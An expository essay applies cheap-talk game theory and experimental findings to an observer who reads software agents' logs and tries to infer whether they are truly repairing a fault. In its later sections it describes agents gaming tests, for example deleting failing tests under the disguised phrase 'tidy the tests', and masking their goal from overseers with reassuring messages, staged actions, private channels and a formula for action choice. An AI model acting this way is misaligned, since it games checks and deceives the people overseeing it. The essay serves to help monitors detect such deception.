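If the receiver ignores every message and sets the budget at 0.5, the sender does equally well whatever it writes. And if what the sender writes has nothing to do with *t*, the receiver is right to ignore it. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this *babbling equilibrium* is stable. The argument holds for any bias and, as Sobel notes, even when the two have identical interests.

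Equilibrium also doesn't determine what the words mean. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if Rayco understood the code. They still think babbling is absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Real listeners start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Sobel describes a more formal reason to doubt babbling, a condition he proposed with Ying Chen and Navin Kartik. In the budget example, an equilibrium fails the condition if a sender whose repair needs nothing would rather have the receiver know this. With a bias of 0.1, that sender wants a budget of 0.1. Babbling fails because it gives the sender 0.5, which is further from 0.1 than the 0 it would get if the receiver knew. With two messages the sender gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so the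 two-message equilibrium passes.

Agents don't always share as much as their interests allow, though. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and wants Rayco to hire her as the manager who chooses between them. In one equilibrium she reveals the answer before she is hired, but this requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Since Rayco can understand a refusal, Farrell and Rabin expect Sally to keep the answer to herself. AI agents that write in ordinary English can also refuse to answer and be understood.

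### Two tests for a promise

Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but a plan can still change, and a message about it can affect what the speaker then wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore test any statement of intent for two properties. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

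When two friends want to have dinner together, "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by shirking no matter what the other does, "I will work hard" fails both, because the speaker has no reason to keep the promise and wants the other player to work hard either way.

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann found a case that passes only one test. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. The table gives Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

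| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope believes Artemis's message "I will hunt stag", she will hunt stag herself. Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But even if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe the message, because she gets 8 instead of 7 when Calliope isn't competing for them. The message is therefore not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives no information about what the hunters will do. Calliope also has a lot to lose by trusting the message, since hunting stag is her better choice only if the probability that Artemis does the same is above 7/8.

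Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still lead both hunters to hunt stag. Farrell had earlier suggested that the answer depends on whether Artemis chooses her prey before or after she speaks. Aumann's objection is compelling if she chooses first, but if she speaks first, being believed may give her a reason to hunt stag.

### An experiment on Aumann's example

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. They played ten rounds, with a new random pairing each time. In each pair, the sender marked a paper form to say whether they intended to play A, the safe option, or B, the cooperative one. If both played B they earned 90 points each, and if both played A they earned 70 each. A player who chose A against B earned 80 and left the partner with 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game.

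Some senders announced before choosing, and others had to choose first. Charness also ran sessions without messages, and a prisoner's dilemma in which playing A against B paid 120.

| Condition | Senders who announced B | Of those, senders who played B | Pairs in which both played B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then announcement | 82% | 57% | 38% |
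| No announcement | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with announcement | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's prediction failed badly when the announcement came first, but was more accurate when the announcement came second. In the second case, groups varied widely. After an announcement of B, senders and receivers cooperated almost always in some groups and almost never in others. On the strictest statistical test, the results in this case did not differ from those without messages.

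For an observer, the more useful figure is how well the announcement separated the people who cooperated from those who did not, and Charness's counts show that it did so poorly. With the announcement first, 296 of the 300 senders who played B had announced it, but so had 19 of the 30 who played A. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. With the choice first the ratio was about 1.5, and in the prisoner's dilemma it was 1.0. (The counts include repeated choices by the same people, and 30 is a small number, so these ratios are rough.)

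Yet senders played B 91% of the time when they announced first and 47% of the time when they chose first. Without messages, players chose B 35% of the time, and a ratio of 1.6 could raise that only to about 46%. Most of the increase must have come from people changing their behavior because a message would be sent, rather than from messages revealing who already planned to cooperate. This is close to what Gilbert claims about the word "agreed". An observer can therefore expect more cooperation from a group whose members announce their plans before acting, but will learn little from the wording of any one announcement. The observer can often tell from the timestamps in a log whether an agent had already acted when it wrote.

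The size of the effect is not settled. Charness cites an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages at once. Players announced B 81% of the time but played it only 42% of the time. Without messages, they played it 19% of the time. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, both players chose B in 84% of pairs. Standard game theory cannot explain the effect of timing, but Zultan (2013) explains it by modelling the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that signals.

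The prisoner's dilemma result suggests that incentives matter more than wording, and another experiment supports this. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares exchanging messages with seeing the partner's previous move in three games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Messages worked better than observed moves in games where messages should in theory be credible, and worse where they should not.

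### What gives words more weight

A signal that is hard to send can separate senders when words alone cannot, provided that it is harder for the senders the listener wants to rule out. In Michael Spence's classic example, able workers study to impress employers because studying is easier for them. In the repository, an agent might write a new test that reproduces the fault. This is part of the job for an agent that is repairing the fault (R), but for one that only wants the tests to pass (T), it is extra work that creates another test to satisfy. However, Sobel shows that there are usually also equilibria in which everyone sends the same hard-to-send signal, and if the owner requires a new test with every change, an observer learns little from finding one.

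When messages are verifiable, a sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If every sender wants the receiver to think highly of it, the best sender will show its evidence. The best of the remaining senders then gains by showing its own, and so on, until the receiver can infer that a sender who stays silent is the worst. Similarly, if an agent writes "tests pass" when it could easily have attached the test output, the observer has reason to wonder whether they did. This inference requires the observer to know that the agent had the evidence. Evidence may also rule out possibilities in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she has shown, but cannot prove that she doesn't play better.

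Most real messages can be faked, but only at some cost. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) adds a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model that grows with the size of the lie. It could represent the risk of being audited and penalized, the work of falsifying a report, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studies, almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so it isn't fooled on average, but a sender who told the truth would seem to have a lower value than it does. The receiver can still tell low-value senders apart, while high-value senders cluster on the strongest claims available. As the cost of lying rises, senders exaggerate less and their messages reveal more. An observer who joins such a group and takes "critical fault" literally will overestimate the fault, even though the agents understand one another well.

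Repeated dealings can also make a promise worth keeping. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Keeping the deal is profitable if each firm will return to full production as soon as the other cheats and both care enough about future profits. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same offer, since it gains while its rival holds back. The offer becomes self-signalling only if the punishment leaves a cheat sufficiently worse off than if there had never been a deal. An observer of software agents should therefore find out whether the same agents will meet again and whether they keep any record of who broke a promise. Agents that start each task with no memory of the last one cannot punish earlier cheating.

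Even when lying is easy and unpunished, some kinds of statement are more credible than others when interests conflict. An agent that overstates every problem may still be believable when it says that one problem is worse than another, because exaggerating both leaves the order unchanged. Sobel reports conditions under which such rankings are credible even though no claim about a single item would be. A receiver can also question two informed senders and compare their answers. If their biases are small, the receiver may be able to keep both honest by responding to any disagreement in a way that neither wants. This doesn't work if the senders can agree on a story first, as members of one group often can.

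Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that an unreliable channel can help both sender and receiver. In the budget example, both can do better on average at almost any level of bias when a small share of messages arrives garbled. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a player with a carrier pigeon that gets through half the time and is sent in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt can make the player willing to send an informative message even when no useful information would be sent over a reliable channel. In this case, an observer who reads the sender's outbox would know more than the receiver.

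### People lie less than the theory assumes

Cheap-talk models usually assume that people have no aversion to lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, tested this assumption with data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether an individual lied, but the researchers know what an honest group would report on average. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the highest report paid a dollar, they earned 62 cents on average. The pattern held when the stakes were 500 times higher and when people repeated the choice up to 50 times.

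To find out why, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. When they raised the chance of a high-paying draw from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who falsely reported a high draw rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a high report had become less suspicious. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. Of the explanations the researchers considered, only those combining a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest fitted all the results.

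These are findings about people, and an observer can't assume that they hold for AI agents. A language model's tendencies come from its training, which may have rewarded honesty, or success on tasks where honesty got in the way. An agent that stops running when its task ends has no reputation to protect unless somebody keeps a record and acts on it. An agent that is honest with its user may not hold messages to another program to the same standard. Some agents may well lie less than people do, but finding out takes experiments on the particular model, ideally in the kind of situation the observer cares about, since even people's reluctance to lie has limits. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders broke 64 of the 71 promises to cooperate.

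### Inferring motives and meanings together

An observer usually knows neither the agents' incentives nor how they use their words, and has to work out both from the same log. Suppose the sender in the budget example described the repair as "large" 70% of the time. It may have a bias of 0.1 and use the word for anything above 0.3. It may be babbling, choosing "large" at random 70% of the time. Or it may have no bias and habitually call anything above 0.3 "large". All three produce the same messages equally often, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the messages alone.

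Other evidence can narrow the choice. If the receiver grants bigger budgets after "large", it does not regard the word as babble. If the observer can also find out how much each repair needed, it will see the cut-off at 0.3. But the bias and the habit both predict that cut-off. To tell them apart, the observer would have to watch the sender describe repairs when it gains nothing from a bigger budget. The cut-off should persist there if it comes from habit and disappear if it comes from bias.

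The same difficulty affects inferences about goals. In the repository, the message "we are repairing the fault" raised the probability of repair from 0.28 to 0.76 because an agent with goal T had a probability of only 0.1 of writing it. Suppose the writer's partner would refuse to help with anything except a repair. An agent with goal T would then have a motive to write the message as often as an honest agent, with a probability of 0.8. If the observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to this motive existing, the message raises the probability of repair only to 0.41. An observer who cannot tell whether the motive exists should look for evidence that an agent with goal T would be unlikely to produce, such as a new test that fails on the old program and passes on the repaired one.

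## Theory when the observer is part of the audience

In the budget example, the sender wrote for one reader. Agents in a real repository often have at least two readers, because the engineers who run them may also read the log, and the agents may know or suspect this. An agent can then use a sentence addressed to a teammate to influence the engineers too.

### Four attitudes towards an overhearer

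The psychologist Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer studied how speakers deal with overhearers. As Shardimgaliev explains in *Disguised Legislation?* (2017), their account starts from the idea that each person in a conversation is responsible for making themselves understood to the others. Speakers don't have this responsibility to overhearers, so they can choose among four attitudes towards them.

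| Attitude | What the speaker does | Example from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Doesn't care whether the overhearer understands | "Same again, line 40." |
| Disclosure | Words the message so that the overhearer can understand it too | "Please fix the rounding in the billing program, which makes the invoice test fail." |
| Concealment | Words the message so that the overhearer can't understand it, and can tell | "Use plan 4." |
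| Disguise | Words the message so that the overhearer wrongly believes they understand it | "Tidy the tests," when both agents know that this means deleting the ones that fail |

When agents conceal something, an observer can at least tell that something is missing, and the reason may be innocent, such as keeping a password out of a log. Disguise leaves no visible gap. It works because the agents share background knowledge, which linguists call *common ground*, that the observer lacks. Legal language also makes disguise possible, since a lawyer reads "action" in a statute as a lawsuit, while anyone else may read it as a movement. The observer can sometimes recover the missing knowledge from what happens next. If one agent writes "tidy the tests", the other deletes two of them, and the first doesn't object, the observer has learned what the phrase meant.

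Clark also distinguishes bystanders, whose presence the speaker knows about, from eavesdroppers, whom the speaker hasn't noticed. An engineer who reads agents' messages is a bystander if the agents' instructions mention monitoring. If the agents are unaware that anyone else reads their messages, they have no reason to disguise them, but an observer can seldom be sure that they are unaware.

### How a second listener changes what the sender says

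*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) extends the theory of cheap talk to a sender with two listeners. The sender knows which of two states is true, but the listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the better one for that listener depends on the state. The sender's reward is the sum of what it gets from the two choices.

In one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a firm has private information that matters both to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its market. The firm always wants to discourage the rival, so the rival learns nothing from a private conversation. Investors, however, can believe what the firm tells them privately. When the firm makes one public announcement to both, it tells the truth if it cares more about investors, and the rival can learn from it too. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*. If the firm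 cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can't believe the announcement either, which is called *subversion*.

The repository case is similar, with the teammate and the observer as the two listeners. Suppose a lead agent knows whether the group's goal is to repair the fault (R) or only to make the tests pass (T), and its teammate needs to know which before it can help. The table gives invented values for what the lead agent gains from each listener believing the true goal instead of the false one.

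| True goal | Gain from the teammate | Gain from the observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| T, with an observer who only comments | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| T, with an observer who stops the work | 2 | −5 | −3 |

If *v* is the gain from the teammate and *w* the gain from the observer, the lead agent can be honest on a shared log only when

$$v_R + w_R \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_T + w_T \ge 0$$

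An observer who only comments can therefore learn the goal from the log, because the lead agent needs its teammate to know it. If the observer would stop the work, a lead agent with goal T does better by claiming R, and then not even the teammate can learn the goal from the claim. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to tell the truth privately to the listener it can be honest with, so strict oversight of one log may push the useful messages elsewhere. An observer who wants to keep reading honest messages has a reason to react mildly to them, though letting the agents continue may do more harm than losing the evidence.

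Adding a second listener can also make a sender honest, even if it would not be honest with either listener alone. Suppose the lead agent wants its teammate to think that any fault is large, so that the teammate helps more, and wants the observer to think that any fault is small, so that the observer asks fewer questions. In private messages, neither listener can believe the lead agent. Now suppose that when the fault is large, telling the truth rather than lying gains the lead agent 3 from the teammate and loses it 1 from the observer. When the fault is small, telling the truth loses it 1 from the teammate and gains it 3 from the observer. On a shared log, honesty gains it 2 in both cases. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, and give the example of a firm that wants to look healthy to the agencies that rate its bonds and poor to its union.

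In their model, a sender who has reason to be honest with each listener privately also has reason to be honest with both together, because the total gain from honesty is the sum of the two separate gains. This doesn't always hold in richer models. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types instead of two and found cases in which private messages are informative but no public message is credible.

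Even a sender that could be believed may prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who wants to keep two employees and knows which of them will be promoted. If both would stay while they are in doubt, the boss does best by revealing nothing. A lead agent with goal T is in a similar position if its teammate already knows what to do and the observer is inclined to assume the goal is repair. It might then write "Let's get the build working", and an observer could easily attribute the vagueness to careless writing.

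The model assumes that both listeners take the same meaning from a public message. That assumption fails when the lead agent disguises its meaning. If its teammate knows that "repair" means "make the tests pass", the lead agent can write "repair" in the shared log, keep the teammate's help and still reassure the observer.

### Masking in the repository

In the repository example, the message "we are repairing the fault" raised R from 0.28 to 0.76 on the assumption that a group with goal T had a probability of only 0.1 of sending it. Now let *q* be the probability that a group with goal T is masking. A masking group sends the message as often as a group that is repairing the fault, with a probability of 0.8, so

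$$P(m \mid T) = 0.1(1-q) + 0.8q = 0.1 + 0.7q$$

$$P(R \mid \text{edit}, m) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.28}{0.8 \times 0.28 + (0.1 + 0.7q) \times 0.72}$$

| Masking probability *q* | Likelihood ratio of the message | R if the message appears | R if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

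A masking probability of 5% is enough to bring R back to 0.70, where it stood before the edit. At about 30%, R and T are equally likely.

T can be split into two hypotheses, an open group with that goal and a masking one. At *q* = 0.5, the observer's probabilities before the message are 0.28 for repair, 0.36 for the open group and 0.36 for the masking group. After the message they are 0.41, 0.07 and 0.53. The message makes the open group much less likely but leaves the odds between repair and masking unchanged, because the message is equally likely under both.

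More messages of the same kind don't solve this. If a group either masks throughout or not at all, a long run of reassuring messages can rule out only the group that doesn't mask. The combined likelihood ratio of any number of messages therefore can't exceed 1/*q*. With *q* at 0.1, the limit is 10, and R can't rise above 0.80. This limit is similar to the one set earlier by a habit of phrasing shared by all instances of a model, but it comes from a motive, which may disappear when the agents think nobody is reading.

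The observer has some basis for estimating *q*. Masking requires the agents to expect a reader and to gain by misleading that reader. If the teammate also believes the reassuring message, it will start repairing the fault, and the lead agent loses the 2 points of help in the table above. That loss is worth accepting if the observer would otherwise stop the work, but not if the observer would only comment. If the teammate has already learned the real goal some other way, masking causes no such loss. Experiments that vary whether models believe they are being observed can also help to estimate *q*.

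### Actions chosen for their effect on an observer

Agents can choose their actions, as well as their messages, to influence an audience, so an observer who distrusts the messages and goes by the edits alone can still be misled. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses actions this way for animated characters. It uses an inverse planner as a simulated viewer and searches for actions that will lead this viewer to a chosen conclusion.

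They used the setting of *Help or Hinder*, with a strong robot and a weak character, here a cube of cheese, in a small kitchen. The cheese wants to reach a coloured tile, and the robot may want to help it, hinder it or neither. To show a helpful robot, the program looks for the script σ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{robot is helping} \mid \sigma_{1:t})$$

where *T* is the length of the script, so the viewer should believe in the robot's helpfulness at every step. Chandra and colleagues showed animations to 98 people. When the robot was helpful and simply planned efficiently, only 6% of viewers on average said it was helping. For animations made with the viewer in mind, the figure was 73%. For hindering, the figures were 29% and 62%. An efficient helper often has little to do, and people took it to be indifferent. So an observer can misread the actions of a group that isn't trying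 to influence anyone.

The program can mislead as well as clarify. When asked for a plot twist, it produced a scene in which a robot pushed the cheese to the cheese's goal tile, then kept pushing until the cheese was trapped against a wall. For the first half of the scene, the simulated viewer believed that the robot was helping. In another study, 35 people compared pairs of animations in which a hopping lamp pulled a box uphill, and some of the lamps only pretended to struggle. When a lamp was pretending, 95.7% of viewers thought its box was heavier than another box of the same weight, and 68.6% thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

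These viewers didn't know that a lamp might be miming, and an observer who had been warned would presumably do better. The kitchen program could also choose where the characters started and whether each of the cheese's unreliable moves succeeded, which a software agent can't do.

An agent can use the same idea while it works. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give an agent a model of its observer and add a bonus to the value of any action that makes the agent's true policy easier to recognise. Their purpose is to make agents easier to understand. If the bonus instead rewards actions that suggest an acceptable goal, the rule describes masking by action:

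$$Q_{\text{mask}}(s,a) = Q_T(s,a) + \alpha \log P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid s,a)$$

The first term is the value of the action for the real goal, T. The second term is larger the more the action makes the observer believe in R, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to that effect.

Performing for an observer makes an agent worse at its task, as Persiani and Hellström found in tests with agents that signalled their true aim. The agents had to get through tunnels while walking on cells of their own colour as much as possible. As α rose from 0 to 5, the measure of how recognisable the policy was rose by a factor of 1.7, while the probability of finishing without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. An agent that pretends to have a different aim would often do even worse at its real task, since it must take steps that serve the other aim.

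### When deeds deserve more trust than words

Some deeds are no harder to fake than words, which removes the usual reason for trusting deeds more. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, studies public actions that require no sacrifice and change nothing, such as issuing symbolic executive orders or co-sponsoring a bill. Politicians take them to show a group of supporters that they are on its side. An agent can do something similar by creating a file called "repair plan" or running the tests once more before editing them.

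As with the workers who study to impress employers, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more a group with goal T would have to sacrifice to produce it than a group with goal R would. In the repository, the sacrifices might be as follows.

| Evidence | Extra cost to a group with goal R | Extra cost to a group with goal T |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "we are repairing the fault" | None | None, if the teammate knows to ignore it |
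| Opening and reading the faulty program | None, since the work requires it | A few seconds |
| Writing a new test that reproduces the fault | Little | The work, and one more test to satisfy |
| Restoring the original test file | None | The passing test, until an agent edits the file again |

Reading the faulty program is an action, but it is so easy to imitate that the observer should give it hardly more weight than the sentence. The new test deserves more weight. Restoring the original test file is convincing only if the observer keeps watching or locks the file. The restoration undoes what a group with goal T wants, but, as in the plot twist, the group can wait for the observer to leave and edit the file again.

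A message is not necessarily credible because it took a lot of effort to send. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies senders who can visibly waste money as well as talk, which makes some outcomes possible that talk alone cannot support. If every sender loses the same amount by wasting money, the waste can help the listener tell them apart only when some gain more than others from the listener's response. In the repository, a group with goal T might gain more from being left alone than a repairing group would, and so be more willing to make the effort. An observer impressed by the effort behind a long and carefully formatted progress report could therefore trust the wrong group.

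A false instruction wastes the time of a teammate who obeys it, so an instruction that visibly changes what a teammate does is better evidence of the group's goal than a remark nobody acts on.

### When private and public messages differ

Suppose agents write to a shared log that they know engineers read, and also send each other direct messages that they believe are private. An observer can read both. The log contains "we are repairing the fault", but one agent has written "just get the tests green" in a direct message. Assume that a group with goal R would send that direct message with probability 0.1, because agents sometimes speak loosely, and that a group with goal T would send it with probability 0.5.

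After the edit, the private message lowers R from 0.28 to 0.07. The public message should then leave R near 0.07. A group with goal T that sends both messages is probably masking, and a masking group is as likely as a repairing one to write the public message, so the public message's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Treating it as independent evidence, with its original ratio of 8, would wrongly raise R to 0.38.

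The difference alone doesn't prove deceit. People write more formally when a manager may read the message, and "get the tests green" may be these agents' shorthand for a repair. An observer can check what the agents called it in private on earlier tasks where they did repair a fault.

A sender may be more honest in private or in public, and Farrell and Gibbons give examples of both. The writer of a recommendation letter may be less honest if the subject will read it, and heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture. But a politician who wants everyone's vote cannot credibly claim in private to side with either liberals or conservatives, and may be more believable when addressing both together. Similarly, an agent that competes with its teammates for computing time might exaggerate in every direct message but be more careful in a log where its teammates can compare its claims. The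 observer has to consider whom the sender had a reason to mislead in each channel.

The choice of channel may also be evidence of a group's goal. Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public, but leave the question open because their two-state model is too simple to answer it. In Bayesian terms, the inference depends on how often groups with each goal would choose the private channel. If a group with goal T does so twice as often as a group without it, the choice has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of T. If the software sends all messages between two agents privately by default, the ratio is 1. Reading a private channel is an advantage only while the agents believe it is private. Once they learn of the observer, they have the same reasons to mask there as on the log.

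### Can an observer test for masking?

One objection is that this reasoning makes the suspicion of a bad goal untestable. If a frank message shows that the group has a bad goal, and a reassuring one shows that the group is hiding it, no message could count in the agents' favour.

Under Bayes' rule, an observer can't count both reassurance and its absence as evidence against the agents. The probabilities that a group with goal T sends the message and that it doesn't must add up to 1, so whatever makes reassurance more likely under T makes its absence less likely. In the table for the repository, full masking leaves R at 0.28 whether or not the message appears. If an observer assumes instead that masking groups overdo it, sending the message with a probability of 0.95 where a repairing group sends it with 0.8, then reassurance lowers R slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25, but silence raises it to 0.61.

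So a suspicion of masking can justify ignoring messages, or giving them slightly negative weight if the observer also trusts silence more, but it can't justify treating everything the agents write as an admission. The suspicion can also be tested against other evidence. A masking group should reassure less when it believes nobody is reading, avoid steps that would be hard to fake, and need some way to keep its own members informed. If an observer looks for these signs where they ought to appear and doesn't find them, *q* should fall. This assumes the record is intact, which the observer must check separately if the agents can edit it.

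Some legal theorists claim, without such checks, that legislators word statutes so that the public reads them one way and judges read them another. One of them says this is probably very common. Shardimgaliev objects that none of them quotes an existing statute that could be read both ways. The same objection applies to an observer who sets *q* at 0.5 because masking is easy to imagine.

No test available now can check one version of the hypothesis, in which a group writes and acts exactly as a repairing group would until an opportunity arises that the observer cannot stage in advance. Its past behaviour would not distinguish it from a repairing group, so the observer would have to estimate its probability from the prior and from what is known about how developers trained the agents. The observer could still limit what such a group would gain by waiting, for instance by keeping the test files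 locked after the task ends.

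## Experiments on people and models that infer a team's goal

The repository example used invented probabilities for every message and edit, but a real observer has to estimate them. To test how well people and AI models do this, researchers have shown them small teams and asked what the members want.

### What an instruction adds to the moves

Ying and colleagues tested their model, which combines an utterance model with inverse planning, against people who watched the same scenes. They designed six versions of the maze with a human, a robot and four gems. They used a planning program to make 20 animated sequences of moves, then changed some moves by hand, partly to make the goal harder to guess. For each sequence they wrote one instruction, such as "Pass me the blue key," which the human gives before anyone moves.

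The experiment included 120 people in the United States. All of them saw the moves, and half also saw the instruction. Each person watched ten sequences, which paused at four or five points so that the viewer could select every gem that seemed likely to be the goal. The first pause came before any move. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal.

| Judgement | People, with instruction | People, without | Model, with instruction | Model, without |
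|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Last | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Before anything had moved, the instruction more than doubled the probability that people gave the true gem. By the last judgement it made a difference of only 0.02. In terms of odds, the instruction was worth a factor of about 3.5 at the start, 1.6 in the middle and 1.4 at the end. (These factors come from averages over many scenes, so they are rough.)

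The factor shrinks because the moves eventually rule out the same gems as the words. In one scene, the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door, which counts against the green and red gems. Viewers who hadn't seen the request still thought green was possible when the robot picked up the blue key. Their judgements came to match those of the other viewers when the robot unlocked the door, since a team that wanted the green gem wouldn't need to open it. Among viewers who had seen an instruction, the probability of the true gem rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 between the first and middle judgements, because the early moves added little to what they had learned from the instruction.

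The instruction helped mainly because it came early in each scene, when it was most of the evidence about the team's goal. This matters to an observer who may need to stop the team and can't wait for the last moves. Someone who only has to report afterwards what the team was doing could have done nearly as well without it. The instruction also made viewers agree more with one another.

The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 when both had the instruction and at 0.925 when neither did. When people had the moves and the instruction but the model had only the moves, the correlation fell to 0.87, which suggests that people were using the words much as the full model does. With an instruction, however, most judgements were close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so ruling out the same gems as people would be enough to give a model a high correlation. Ying and colleagues noticed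 that their model could go wrong when the human stood still for a few extra steps.

The researchers wrote every instruction in this experiment to match the moves that followed, so viewers had no reason to doubt the instructions, and the model could not treat any of them as false. The results therefore show how much honest messages help an observer, but not how people would weigh a message that conflicted with the moves. They do suggest that a false message would do the most harm at the start, when the observer has no moves to check it against.

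### When the speaker may be lying

In 2024, Shi and colleagues included lies in MuMA-ToM, the question set that contains the case of John, Mary and the beer. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions in which one person may help, hinder or ignore the other. Video shows part of each interaction, and text gives the rest as a conversation or a description of events.

A third of the questions are about what a person believes about the room, a third about whether that person means to help or hinder the other, and a third about what that person thinks the other wants. None of them is directly about the pair's joint goal, but an observer has to be able to tell helping from hindering to know whether the pair has one.

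The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original tests. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Observer | Belief about the room | Help or hinder | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
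| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score of the multimodal models, which accept video or images as well as text. Llava did nearly as well as people on beliefs about the room but little better than guessing on helping and hindering. Shi and colleagues found that most models could handle questions that said the speaker wanted to help but failed on those that said the speaker wanted to hinder. BIP-ALM, an earlier inverse-planning method that was built for one person acting alone and does not represent what one person wants for another, did no better than guessing overall.

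LIMP is Shi and colleagues' own method, and its name stands for Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro first describes the actions in the video, and GPT-4o uses the text to fill in what Gemini missed, such as which object someone picked up. GPT-4o then turns each answer option into a hypothesis *H* about person *i*'s beliefs, motive and view of the other's goal. LIMP scores each hypothesis by

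$$P(H \mid a, u) \propto P(H)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_{i,t} \mid h_t, H)\;P(u_{i,t} \mid h_t, H)$$

Here *a* stands for actions, *u* for utterances, and *h*ₜ for the starting state plus everything both people did and said before step *t*. GPT-4o supplies both probabilities at each step. In one example, a person puts a potato in the fridge and later talks to someone who is looking for it. GPT-4o assigns a low probability to "I found a potato inside fridge" if the speaker means to hinder, so hearing it would count against hindering.

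LIMP therefore uses a language model to generate what a speaker would say under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule to infer her motive from what she said. The model never has to detect a lie, which is harder. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, he looks there, and it isn't. To detect a lie, the model must work out what Jessica knew, what she expected Kevin to do and why she would want that, while several explanations fit part of the evidence. Generating a lie is easier because the model starts with the explanation. If Jessica knows that the magazine is on the table and doesn't want Kevin to find it, she will name some other place.

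GPT-4o scored 50.6% when it answered the questions directly, and only 53.2% when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions. Removing LIMP's inverse-planning step lowered its score by about 21 percentage points, to 55.3%.

An observer of the repository could use the same method to replace some invented numbers. The observer would give a model the log so far and ask how likely an agent would be to write "we are repairing the fault" if it only wanted the tests to pass, rather than ask whether the agents are honest. The result would depend on which hypotheses the observer includes, so this method can't reveal an agent with a motive to mislead its partner unless one of the hypotheses describes such an agent.

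### The speaker's knowledge

The question about Jessica specifies that she knows what is in the cabinet. Without that information, what she says could be an honest mistake. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Jessica either knows that the magazine is on the table or wrongly believes that it is in the cabinet. If she wants to help, she names the cabinet with a probability of 0.5 when she believes the magazine is there and 0.02 when she knows it isn't. If she wants to hinder, the two probabilities are swapped.

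| Probability that Jessica knew | Likelihood ratio of "in the cabinet" for hindering |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 25 |

Jessica's false statement is strong evidence of a bad motive if she certainly knew it was false, but it is no evidence if the observer thinks she was equally likely to have known or been mistaken. An observer who has seen inside the cabinet can easily forget that Jessica may not have.

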